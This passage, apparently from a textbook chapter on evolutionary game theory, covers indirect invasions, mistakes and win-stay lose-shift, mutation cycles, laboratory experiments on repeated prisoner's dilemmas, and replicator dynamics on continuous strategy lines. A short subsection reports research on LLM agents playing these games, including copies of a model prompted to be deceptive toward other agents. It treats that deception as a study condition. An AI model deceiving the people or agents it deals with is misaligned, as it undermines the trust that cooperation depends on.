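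García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because a neutral mutant opens the way for a second mutant that could not have spread on its own. Their earlier article, *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), proves that if the continuation probability δ is large enough, every equilibrium can be invaded this way. These invasions matter because the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. For large δ, any average payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation can occur in an equilibrium, so we can predict little about how much people will cooperate from the definition of equilibrium alone.

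To see whether populations take these paths, García and van Veelen simulated strategies as small machines. Each state of a machine specifies a move and the next state for each possible move by the opponent. Tit for tat needs two states. Mutations add a state, delete a state, change a move or change a transition, so any machine can eventually turn into any other. The population began with only defectors, and δ was 0.75. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria, but repeatedly shifted between cooperative and uncooperative ones. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of these shifts in populations above 500, and up to 100% in a population of 1,000.

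García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies cannot prevent the collapse of cooperation, because those strategies also have neutral mutants. Their theorem assumes that players never make mistakes, and the argument changes when they do.

### What mistakes change

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they take turns defecting until another accident. Over a very long relationship with rare errors, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.25 instead of 3, however rare the errors are. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players still earns nearly 3, so unconditional cooperation can spread without random drift.

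A rule called win-stay, lose-shift avoids both problems. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two players using this rule defects by accident, that player gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and return to cooperation, so an error interrupts mutual cooperation for only two rounds. Against an unconditional cooperator, a win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by accident earns 5 and keeps defecting until the next error. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than the rest and cannot spread by random drift. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that the rule succeeded in evolutionary simulations of many strategies that choose partly at random.

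Errors can also make a strategy evolutionarily stable. Because they make every sequence of moves possible, two rules that respond differently to some sequence will usually earn different payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. But if errors are very rare, these payoff differences are tiny. Drift can still outweigh them in a population of a few hundred, so indirect invasions may continue in practice.

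The success of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the payoffs. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector gets 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also average 3 with each other in an endless game without errors. The defector does better than this if there are rare errors. It also does better if δ is below 1, because it gets the 5 first. Defectors can therefore invade win-stay, lose-shift directly under Axelrod's payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 4, the defector would average only 2.5, and win-stay, lose-shift would resist invasion in long relationships.

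### Mutation and cycles of cooperation

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modeled a finite population with mutation in which players always defect, always cooperate or play tit for tat. Tit for tat had a slightly reduced payoff because a player who uses it has to keep track of the opponent's moves. The population cycled from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. In the long run, it could spend almost all its time at tit for tat, even though always defecting was the only strict Nash equilibrium.

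The average depends on how long the population stays at each stage. Defectors spread quickly among unconditional cooperators because they earn 5 instead of 3. Tit for tat can replace defectors once its share rises above *p*\* by chance, and *p*\* is very low in long relationships. Unconditional cooperators replace tit for tat slowly because they earn only slightly more.

Without mutation, the replicator equation gives a different result. Toupo and colleagues found that any cost of using tit for tat, however small, lets unconditional cooperation replace it, after which defectors take over for good. They then allowed a single kind of mutation at a time, such as a small share of tit-for-tat players turning into unconditional cooperators. Depending on the mutation rate and the cost, this population ends up in one of three ways:

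- Defectors take over from almost every starting state.
- The population follows a stable cycle through all three strategies, though some starting states still lead to defection.
- It settles at a steady mixture with substantial cooperation, again with defection as the alternative.

Stable cycles appeared for all six possible one-way mutations, always in the same direction.

Among people, tit for tat can plausibly mutate into unconditional cooperation through mistakes in copying. An imitator sees another player's moves but not the rule behind them, and when everyone cooperates, someone who plays tit for tat makes the same moves as someone who always cooperates. The imitator may therefore copy the cooperation without the readiness to retaliate.

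*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that intermediate mutation rates sustain cooperation even when its benefit is barely larger than its cost. The calculation for δ = 0.75 suggests one possible reason. If mutation keeps a few defectors present, they start to spread as soon as unconditional cooperators exceed one third of the population. This makes unconditional cooperators rarer again, long before they reach the two thirds at which defectors would win.

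The pattern of mutation affects cooperation, as does its rate. Most models assume that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) replaces this assumption with other reasonable patterns and finds less cooperation.

### Does imitation select an equilibrium?

Since repeated games have so many equilibria, it would be useful if the dynamics picked one. Within a fixed list of strategies they often do, but the choice changes with the list. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, worked this out for an endless game with rare errors, in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*. They determined where a large population with very rare mutation spends almost all of its time:

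| Strategies admitted | Result | If *b* = 2.5 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, tit for tat | Tit for tat whenever *b* > *c* | Tit for tat |
| The same, plus always cooperate | Always defect | Always defect |
| Always defect, always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift if *b*/*c* is above 3 and payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction | Always defect |
| All four | Win-stay lose-shift if *b*/*c* is above 2 | Win-stay lose-shift |

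The last two rows show that a strategy can determine the result even if it dies out. When win-stay, lose-shift competes only with defectors, it has the larger basin of attraction only if *b*/*c* is above 3. A lower ratio is enough when tit for tat is also present, because tit for tat can invade defectors more easily and win-stay, lose-shift then replaces it.

Adding a fifth strategy changes the outcome again. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, a simulated population of 10,000 using the four strategies spends 92% of its time at always defect. If the population can also use a generous version of tit for tat, which forgives one defection in ten, it spends 67% of its time at that strategy and only 30% at always defect. If the generous version forgives half of all defections, the population spends 89% of its time at always defect. The payoffs do not determine which degree of generosity a modeller should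 include.

The second row also contradicts the 2005 result, in which the same three strategies led to tit for tat. The models differ in whether players make errors. Errors increase unconditional cooperators' advantage over tit for tat from small to large.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that the popular set of always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate is biased, because two of the three strategies cooperate with each other. When payoffs have little influence on who copies whom, cooperative strategies are more common just because there are more of them in the set. García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of the same complexity. A strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move consists of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight such strategies. In their simulations of 20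 players, the full set produced somewhat less cooperation than the popular three.

This is a sensible check, but the modeller still has to decide how much players can remember. If rules can also use the player's own last move, as win-stay, lose-shift does, there are 32 that never choose at random. García and van Veelen's machines have no memory limit, and populations of them never settle on a single equilibrium. How much such a population cooperates on average depends on which mutations are likely.

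Evolution therefore does not consistently select either cooperation or defection in repeated games. The mechanisms behind the different results are more reliable than the results. Longer relationships lower the threshold for reciprocity in every version with tit for tat and defectors, and defectors can always exploit cooperators who never retaliate.

The long-run results are also averages over many transitions, which depend on rare mutations or drift. People who have played for an hour, or firms that have competed for a decade, may not have gone through even one. For them, the starting mix of strategies matters more than the long-run average. If δ is 0.75 and everyone plays either tit for tat or constant defection, a group that starts with 30% tit for tat players moves towards cooperation, and one that starts with 10% moves towards defection.

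## What experiments on repeated games show

To run a repeated game without a known last round, experimenters let a computer decide at random after every round whether the same two people play again. They call the rounds a pair plays together a match. After each match, everyone gets a new partner, but the payoffs and the continuation probability δ stay the same. A session usually contains enough matches to show whether cooperation spreads or dies out as people gain experience.

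### The threshold as a predictor

In a population of tit-for-tat players and players who always defect, the threshold *p*\* from the previous section is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) used this size to predict how much people cooperate.

Let *g* be the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, both in units of the gain from mutual cooperation:

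*g* = (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*) and ℓ = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*).

Dividing the top and bottom of *p*\* by *R* − *P* gives

size of the basin = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + *g* − ℓ)].

The formula applies when δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*). If δ is lower, defecting earns more even against a partner who is certain to play tit for tat, so the basin is 100%. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give *g* = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, and at δ = 0.75 the basin is again 20%.

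In the replicator equation this number is a share of the population, but for one person in a laboratory it is a belief about what the partner will do. If the basin is 80%, opening with cooperation is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 80% sure that the partner will reciprocate. If the basin is smaller than 50%, cooperating is worthwhile even for someone who thinks both strategies are equally likely, and game theorists call cooperation risk dominant.

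### Six versions of one game

Dal Bó and Fréchette ran 18 sessions with 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 matches against anonymous partners drawn at random from the same session. Defecting against a cooperator always paid 50 points, mutual defection 25, and cooperating with a defector 12. The payoff for mutual cooperation, *R*, was 32, 40 or 48 points, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a match:

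| δ | *R* | Basin of always defecting | Cooperation in the first match | Cooperation in all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first match, cooperation had little relation to the size of defection's basin of attraction. Across all matches, cooperation was higher when the basin was smaller, except that it was lower with a basin of 72% than with one of 81%.

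The table also allows a rough test of the replicator equation. Suppose everyone who cooperated at the start of the first match was playing tit for tat and everyone else always defected. The equation then predicts that cooperation spreads if its starting share exceeds the basin and declines otherwise. Average cooperation moved in the predicted direction in five of the six versions. With δ = 3/4 and *R* = 40, for example, 37% started out cooperating, above the threshold of 27%, and cooperation averaged 61% over all matches. With δ = 1/2 and *R* = 40, 54% cooperated at first, below the threshold of 72%, and cooperation averaged 19%.

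The exception is δ = 1/2 with *R* = 48, where 57% started out cooperating, above the threshold of 38%, yet cooperation averaged only 39% over all matches. Near the threshold both strategies earn about the same, so experience gives people little reason to change. The threshold is unstable under the replicator equation, but average cooperation stayed close to it.

Cooperation continued to change for a long time. When the basin was below 50%, first-round cooperation rose from 47% in matches that began within the first 10 rounds of a session to 71% in those that began between rounds 111 and 120. First-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium but the basin was above 50%, and from 29% to 6% when cooperation was not an equilibrium. Sessions with the same payoffs also diverged. Of the nine sessions with basins below 50%, six had more cooperation in the last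 match than in the first, and three had less.

### A survey of 141 sessions

A single laboratory's result might depend on its students or instructions. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, therefore pooled the data of 15 articles, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 141 sessions, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Some of the combinations are one-shot games, with a basin of 100%. The average first-round cooperation rates were:

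| Match | Basin above 50% | Basin of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 63% |

The data on about 73% of the participants came from articles that one or both of the survey's authors wrote, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

A higher δ raises cooperation much more once players have experience. Early experimenters gave each person a single match per treatment and found only a modest effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette used pooled data to estimate how people in one such experiment, from 1978, would have behaved over more matches. They estimated that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

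Among combinations of payoffs and δ where the basin of attraction of always defecting was below 50%, a basin 10 percentage points smaller was associated with about 11 points more cooperation by the fifteenth match. Above 50%, the basin's size made no significant difference. Even a basin well below 50% doesn't guarantee cooperation. With δ = 0.875, cooperation in the seventh match was 86% in a game with a 5% basin, but only about a third in two games with basins of 29% and 35%.

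The survey also covers which strategies people use. Researchers usually estimate the mixture of strategies, plus a rate of mistakes, that makes the observed choices most likely. In some experiments, participants wrote down complete strategies instead. Always defecting, tit for tat and grim (which defects forever after the partner's first defection) together made up the majority in 15 of the 17 treatments examined. Grim and tit for tat earn the same against constant defectors and against each other, so the basin is the same for both. Win-stay, lose-shift, which won many of the simulations in the previous section, never made up a sizeable share.

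### A rival measure

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), whatever the value of ℓ. Yet people cooperate less when ℓ is larger, presumably because they are unsure of their partners. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo proposed a criterion in 2011 that takes this into account. From five axioms, one of which gives *g* and ℓ equal weight, they derived a critical continuation probability of

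(*g* + ℓ)/(1 + *g* + ℓ),

below which they expect everyone to defect. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this is 0.6. Researchers use the difference between δ and the critical value, Δ, as an index of how favourable a game is to cooperation. It is zero exactly when the basin is 50%.

Δ and the basin are hard to tell apart because their correlation across the survey's seventh matches is −0.92. They rank one pair of games in the New York experiment differently. Δ is −0.07 for δ = 3/4 with *R* = 32 and −0.11 for δ = 1/2 with *R* = 40, so the first game is more favourable to cooperation according to Δ, but less favourable according to the basin. People cooperated more in the first game (26% against 19%), as Δ predicts. One pair is weak evidence, but a larger comparison also slightly favours Δ.

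### Learning from one's own matches

That comparison is by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, who collected 161 sessions with 232,298 choices. They set out to predict how much a session's participants would cooperate without using any of their choices. In their model, the probability that a person cooperates in the first round of a match is

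1/(1 + e^(−(α + βΔ + *E*))),

where *E* stands for the person's experience and starts at zero. After each match, the person's total payoff times a constant λ is added to *E* if they opened with cooperation and subtracted if they opened with defection. Payoffs are in units where mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. The best-fitting values are α = −0.27, β = 1.29 and λ = 0.18.

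When *g* = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8, Δ is zero and a newcomer cooperates with probability 43%. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, the probability of cooperating in the next match rises to 66%. If the newcomer instead defects against a cooperator and both then defect for four rounds, the newcomer earns 3 in total and the probability falls to 31%.

After the first round, everyone in the model follows the same fixed rule, which depends only on the previous round. Players almost always cooperate if both cooperated and almost never if both defected. If only one cooperated, each cooperates with a probability of about 36%.

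To measure accuracy, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder repeatedly fitted each method to some sessions and predicted the average cooperation rate in others. In the harder version of the test, the games to be predicted had values of Δ outside the range used for fitting. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors, in percentage points:

| Method | Similar games | Different games |
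|---|---|---|
| The same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| A straight line in Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| The best machine-learning algorithm | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| The learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 |

Replacing Δ with the basin made the predictions slightly worse. Δ accounts for most of the improvement over a constant prediction, and learning adds a smaller but statistically significant amount. The model's small edge over the machine-learning algorithms is not significant for similar games.

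Learning also explains why Δ predicts cooperation as well as it does. In sessions with Δ below zero, people who opened with defection nearly always earned more on average than those who opened with cooperation, and cooperation declined. When Δ was above 0.15, cooperation increased. Between zero and 0.15, both groups earned about the same and cooperation stayed around 50%. According to the model, about 88% of the variation in cooperation between games in the last match comes from what people experienced, and the rest from their initial response to the payoffs.

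### Private learning or copying?

Neither the basin of attraction nor the learning model requires people to copy each other, and these experiments gave them little opportunity to do so. Participants saw only their own matches. They could not see what people in other matches earned, so proportional imitation of a randomly chosen member of the population was impossible.

Participants could still have copied their partners, but a constant defector always earns more than a tit-for-tat partner, so copying partners who earned more would have spread only defection. Cooperation must therefore have risen in favourable games for another reason, such as people comparing their own results across matches.

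In the survey's data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. A previous match that lasted ten rounds longer added another 6 points. Dal Bó and Fréchette interpret the first effect as people revising their beliefs about how many others cooperate, though simple conformity would also produce it.

The basin's success is therefore evidence for a payoff comparison that imitation and private learning share. Börgers and Sarin showed that reinforcement learning can even lead to the replicator equation. But the learning that fits these experiments departs from the equation in the long run, because neither strategy has to take over. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 people playing 10,000 matches of the New York game with δ = 1/2 and *R* = 48. The median group cooperated 40% of the time, and 90% of the groups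 cooperated between 0% and 79% of the time. Chance in who meets whom and how long matches last can thus lead identical groups to different levels of cooperation.

### Language-model agents

Simulations can include the copying that laboratory sessions leave out, and several recent studies do this with large language models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The design comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude and turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Attitudes then spread according to payoff in a population of 12 agents until only one attitude was left.

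If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive attitude would take over a third of the time from an equal start. It did so less often in every case, but the figure depended on the prompt:

| Model | Direct request | Real-world scenario | Model revises its own strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% |
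| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The low figures fit the theory, since with 1,000 rounds tit for tat needs to make up only about 0.05% of the population to spread among constant defectors. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake, aggression won more often for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. When 8 of the 12 agents also started out aggressive, aggression won between 52% and 77% of the time, compared with 67% by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar used only one set of strategies per model and prompt, so another set might give different figures.

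Cooperation did worse in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and either a selfish or a collective attitude. The users' agents played 20-round group dilemmas, such as contributing to a public good, in groups of 4 or 64. Users then copied one another by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Payoffs were scaled between 0 and 1, so the probability of copying ranged only from 27% to 73%. Even with this weak selection, populations playing in the larger groups became mostly selfish and had low total payoffs. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a particular defector as tit for tat does.

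In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) applied the replicator equation to measured payoffs from 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. The players were copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, prompted to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. The researchers resampled the games 2,000 times to allow for chance. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the samples and an all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, the main attractor was an all-benevolent population, stable in 70% of the samples, and deceptive agents died out.

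Such results apply only to the prompts that produced the payoffs. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds and described the same strategic personality in two formats. Cooperation fell from 98% with the plain format to 23% with the descriptive one, and the average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Payoff differences this large can change which strategies spread, so a replicator model based on one wording may not apply to another.

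## Convergence when the strategies lie on a line

Prices, quantities and policy positions can vary continuously, unlike the choice between tit for tat and constant defection, so a population of firms or candidates can spread out along a line of strategies. The population's state is then a distribution over that line instead of a list of shares. The replicator equation stays almost the same, but convergence can mean several things on a line, and an equilibrium that would attract nearby populations in a game with separate strategies may not attract them here.

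### The equation for a distribution

Let *P* be the distribution of strategies over an interval, so that *P*(*A*) is the share of the population whose strategy lies in the set *A*, such as all positions between 0.50 and 0.60. Let *u*(*x*) be the average payoff of strategy *x* against opponents drawn from *P*, and *ū* the population's average payoff. The share using strategies in *A* then changes at the rate

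*P*(*A*)′ = ∫_*A* (*u*(*x*) − *ū*) *P*(d*x*).

The integral adds up how far everyone in *A* is ahead of the average. If *A* is a single strategy that a share *x*ᵢ of people use, this reduces to the familiar *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*). If people are spread smoothly along the line with density *p*(*x*), the density at each point changes at the rate *p*(*x*)(*u*(*x*) − *ū*). Oechssler and Riedel (2001) proved in *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces* that the equation has exactly one solution from every starting distribution if payoffs are bounded. This holds even if payoffs jump, as when two people bargain over a sum and both get nothing if their demands exceed it by a cent.

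Proportional imitation leads to this equation too. The derivation is the same as with separate strategies, except that an integral over the distribution replaces the sum over strategies. The economist Man-Wah Cheung has studied such imitation rules on continuous strategy sets in general.

As before, a strategy that is absent at the start never appears. If everyone starts between 0.2 and 0.4, nobody ever uses 0.5, however high its payoff would be. Real imitators may miscopy 0.50 as 0.51 and so introduce new strategies. Cressman and Hofbauer (2004), in *Measure Dynamics on a One-Dimensional Continuous Trait Space*, leave such errors out of the equation and consider starting populations that already contain the alternatives.

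### When two populations count as close

An equilibrium is stable if populations that start close to it stay close, and it is attracting if they also converge to it. With finitely many strategies, two populations are close if the share of each strategy is nearly the same in both. When the strategies lie on a line, this definition of closeness is very strict.

The strict measure, the variational distance, is twice the largest difference between two populations in the share using any given set of strategies. It ranges from 0 to 2. If everyone in one population is at 0.50 and everyone in another is at 0.51, the set containing only 0.50 has a share of 100% in the first and 0% in the second, so the distance is 2.

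The weak measure, called the Prohorov distance, also takes into account how far apart the strategies are. The distance between a population and one in which everyone uses *x* is the smallest number ε such that a share of at most ε is more than ε away from *x*. The following table compares four populations with one in which everyone is at 0.50:

| Population | Strict distance | Weak distance |
|---|---|---|
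| Everyone at 0.51 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Everyone at 0.99 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 99% at 0.50, 1% at 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51 | 2 | 0.01 |

Oechssler and Riedel defend the strict measure on evolutionary grounds. A few mutants can turn the population at 0.50 into the one in the third row, but turning it into the one in the first row would require everyone to mutate at once. Unlike the weak measure, the strict one also works with discontinuous payoffs.

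A population that starts out smoothly spread can never converge to a single point, such as 0.50, under the strict measure. Nobody is exactly at 0.50, so the distance stays at 2 even if everyone ends up within a millionth of that point. Weak convergence avoids this problem because it only requires the share inside any interval around 0.50, however narrow, to approach 100%. This is the more natural meaning of convergence for firms or candidates that adjust by small amounts.

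### An unstable strict equilibrium

In a game with finitely many strategies, a strict Nash equilibrium always attracts nearby populations. Oechssler and Riedel found a counterexample on the line from −1 to 1, in which a player using *x* against *y* earns

−*x*⁴ + 4*xy*.

If everyone else uses 0, a player who uses *x* earns −*x*⁴, so 0 is the only best reply and a strict equilibrium. If a share ε of the population switches to another strategy *x*, the people at 0 still earn 0, but those at *x* sometimes meet each other and earn 4ε*x*² − *x*⁴ on average. This is positive if ε is above *x*²/4.

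For mutants at 0.1, the threshold is 0.25% of the population. A group of 1% earns 0.0003 more than the people at 0, and its lead grows as it spreads, so eventually everyone moves to 0.1. For mutants at 0.01, the threshold is 0.0025%. Any group of mutants, however small, can therefore take over if its strategy is close enough to 0, so the equilibrium is unstable even under the strict measure.

If players could choose only multiples of 0.1, the equilibrium would be stable, since a group at 0.1 or −0.1 would spread only if it made up more than 0.25% of the population. With multiples of 0.01, the equilibrium would still be stable, but its basin of attraction would be much smaller. Oechssler and Riedel see the example as a warning about some strict equilibria in finite games.

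The equilibrium is an ESS, because each mutant strategy fails when it is rare enough. When strategies lie on a line, this is not enough to guarantee stability. Oechssler and Riedel proved that a population in which everyone plays the same strategy is stable under the strict measure if it is uninvadable, meaning that every mutant fails when its share is below the same threshold. If payoffs are also continuous, populations that start close to it under the strict measure converge to it weakly.

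### Normally distributed strategies

The behaviour of a spread-out population is easiest to follow if the payoff is

*ax*² + *bxy*,

where *x* is the player's own strategy and *y* the opponent's. The number *a* measures how payoffs change with distance from 0, and *b* how much it pays to be on the same side of 0 as the opponent.

This form is more general than it looks. Terms that depend only on the opponent's strategy change everyone's payoff equally, so they cancel out of the replicator equation. Adding a term *dx* to the payoff moves the equilibrium from 0 to −*d*/(2*a* + *b*), and measuring strategies from that point restores the original form. Smooth payoff functions usually have approximately this form near an equilibrium.

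Suppose strategies follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *V*. Someone at *x* earns *ax*² + *bmx* on average, and the population's average payoff is *a*(*m*² + *V*) + *bm*². Subtracting gives

*u*(*x*) − *ū* = *a*[(*x* − *m*)² − *V*] + (2*a* + *b*)*m*(*x* − *m*).

If *a* is negative, the first term reduces the share of people far from the mean, so the distribution narrows. The second term favours one side of the mean and shifts the distribution. Neither changes its bell shape. The population therefore stays normal, and the replicator equation reduces to two equations:

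*V*′ = 2*aV*²

*m*′ = (2*a* + *b*)*Vm*.

The variance does not depend on the mean or on *b*. For negative *a*, the solutions are

*V*(*t*) = *V*₀/(1 + 2|*a*|*V*₀*t*)

*m*(*t*) = *m*₀(1 + 2|*a*|*V*₀*t*)^((2*a* + *b*)/(2|*a*|)),

where *V*₀ and *m*₀ are the starting values. After a long time the variance is about 1/(2|*a*|*t*), whatever it was at the start. The mean goes to 0 exactly when 2*a* + *b* is negative.

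The table shows the results for *a* = −1 when the mean and the variance both start at 1:

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 12 | *t* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, for any *b* | 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Mean, *b* = 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Mean, *b* = 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Mean, *b* = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, *b* = 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

In every row people become more alike, but they gather at 0 only if *b* is less than 2. With *b* = 2 the game rewards players for matching their opponents, so the population gathers around its starting mean. With *b* = 3 the population moves away from 0 forever.

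Convergence is slower than in the hawk–dove game, where the distance from equilibrium halves at regular intervals. On a line, the remaining strategies and their payoffs become more similar over time, so imitators have less reason to switch. The mean also moves more slowly as the variance shrinks. It still converges to 0 because the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*. If the variance shrank like 1/*t*², the mean would level off before reaching 0.

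### Four conditions for stability

The numbers *a* and *b* also determine whether an equilibrium at 0 meets four conditions that theorists use for strategies on a line. The conditions compare payoffs in populations where everyone uses the same strategy:

| Condition | Meaning | Payoff *ax*² + *bxy* |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | If everyone is at 0, any other strategy earns less | *a* < 0 |
| Convergence stability | If everyone is at a strategy near 0, a small step towards 0 pays and a small step away does not | 2*a* + *b* < 0 |
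| Continuously stable strategy (CSS) | Both of the above | *a* < 0 and 2*a* + *b* < 0 |
| Neighbourhood invader strategy | If everyone is at a strategy near 0, a newcomer at 0 earns more than they do | *a* + *b* < 0 |

The condition for convergence stability comes from comparing a newcomer at *x* with a population at *y*. The newcomer's lead is

(*x* − *y*)[*a*(*x* + *y*) + *by*],

which is close to (*x* − *y*)(2*a* + *b*)*y* for a small step. If *y* is positive and 2*a* + *b* is negative, the newcomer leads when *x* is below *y*, and so closer to 0. For a newcomer at 0, the lead is exactly −(*a* + *b*)*y*².

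When *a* is negative, every neighbourhood invader strategy is a CSS, but not every CSS is a neighbourhood invader strategy. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1.5, for example, 0 is a CSS, but only newcomers who move part of the way towards it do better than the rest of the population. In a population at 1, everyone gets a payoff of 0.5. A newcomer at 0.75, the best reply, gets 0.5625, and a newcomer at 0 gets 0.

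*On the Stability of CSS under the Replicator Dynamic* (Louge 2010) describes an auction with the same property. Two bidders each have a private value for an object, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder pays their own bid. A bidder with value *v* bids *v*ˣ/2, and the strategy is the exponent *x*. The equilibrium is *x* = 1, at which people bid half their value. When everyone uses *x* = 2, and so bids less than at equilibrium, the average payoff is 0.208. A newcomer who uses *x* = 1 earns only 0.200, but one who uses an exponent in between, *x* = 1.63, earns 0.210. Near the equilibrium, payoffs in this auction behave like those with *a* = −1 and *b* = 1.5.

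An ESS that is not convergence stable can still look stable under the strict measure. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 3, mutants who make up less than a third of the population do worse than the people at 0, whatever their *x*, so 0 is uninvadable. But if everyone moves to 0.01, the best reply is 0.015, and the population moves further from 0. Under the strict measure, the population at 0.01 is not close to the population at 0, so the measure does not detect this instability.

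### Convergence and gaps

The normal distribution has no gaps, because some people use strategies in every interval. Cressman and Hofbauer showed that gaps matter for other distributions. They considered payoffs of the form *ax*² + *bxy* with negative *a* and strategies on an interval that has 0 in its interior:

- If 2*a* + *b* is negative, the population converges weakly to 0 whenever the starting strategies fill an interval containing 0.
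- If *a* + *b* is also negative, the starting strategies may have gaps, as long as some people are at 0 or arbitrarily close to it.

The proof of the first result removes dominated strategies step by step. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1.5 again, and strategies from −1 to 1, the best reply to the highest strategy, 1, is 0.75. Of two strategies above 0.75, the lower one therefore earns more against every opponent, so the share of people above 0.75 shrinks towards zero. Once hardly anyone is above 0.75, the best reply to the highest remaining opponents is 0.56, and the strategies above that die out too. After ten rounds the upper bound is 0.06. The same argument works from below, so the population converges to 0.

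Each round works only if some people already use the strategies that do better. Suppose the population uses only 0 and 1. If a share *q* is at 0, the people at 1 earn 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average, and those at 0 earn nothing. If *q* starts below one third, everyone ends up at 1, even though 0 is a CSS. Replacing 1 with 0.01 makes the payoff differences smaller but leaves the threshold at one third.

Rounding can have a similar effect. If strategies must be multiples of 0.1, people in a population at 0.1 earn 0.005 each. A newcomer at 0 earns nothing and one at 0.2 loses 0.01, so the population can stay at 0.1. With a finer grid, the population can still stop short of 0, but closer to it.

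If *a* + *b* is negative, gaps do no harm, because 0 does better than average in every other population. The lead of someone at 0 over the average is

−*aV* − (*a* + *b*)*m*²,

where *V* and *m* are the variance and mean of the population, whatever the shape of its distribution. Both terms are positive or zero, and at least one is positive unless everyone is at 0.

If 2*a* + *b* is positive, the population usually gathers at one end of the interval, and the starting distribution determines which end. The population still gathers at 0 from some starting distributions, such as an even spread from −1 to 1 or one with a large enough share of people exactly at 0.

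### Splitting into two groups

When *a* is positive, strategies far from 0 have an advantage, but 0 can still be convergence stable if *b* is negative enough. Let *a* = 1 and *b* = −3, with strategies from −1 to 1. If everyone is at 0.5, they earn −0.5 each. A newcomer at 0.4 earns −0.44 and one at 0.6 earns −0.54, so a uniform population that changes by small steps moves towards 0. Once it arrives, newcomers at 0.1 and −0.1 both earn 0.01 while those at 0 earn nothing, so the population spreads out.

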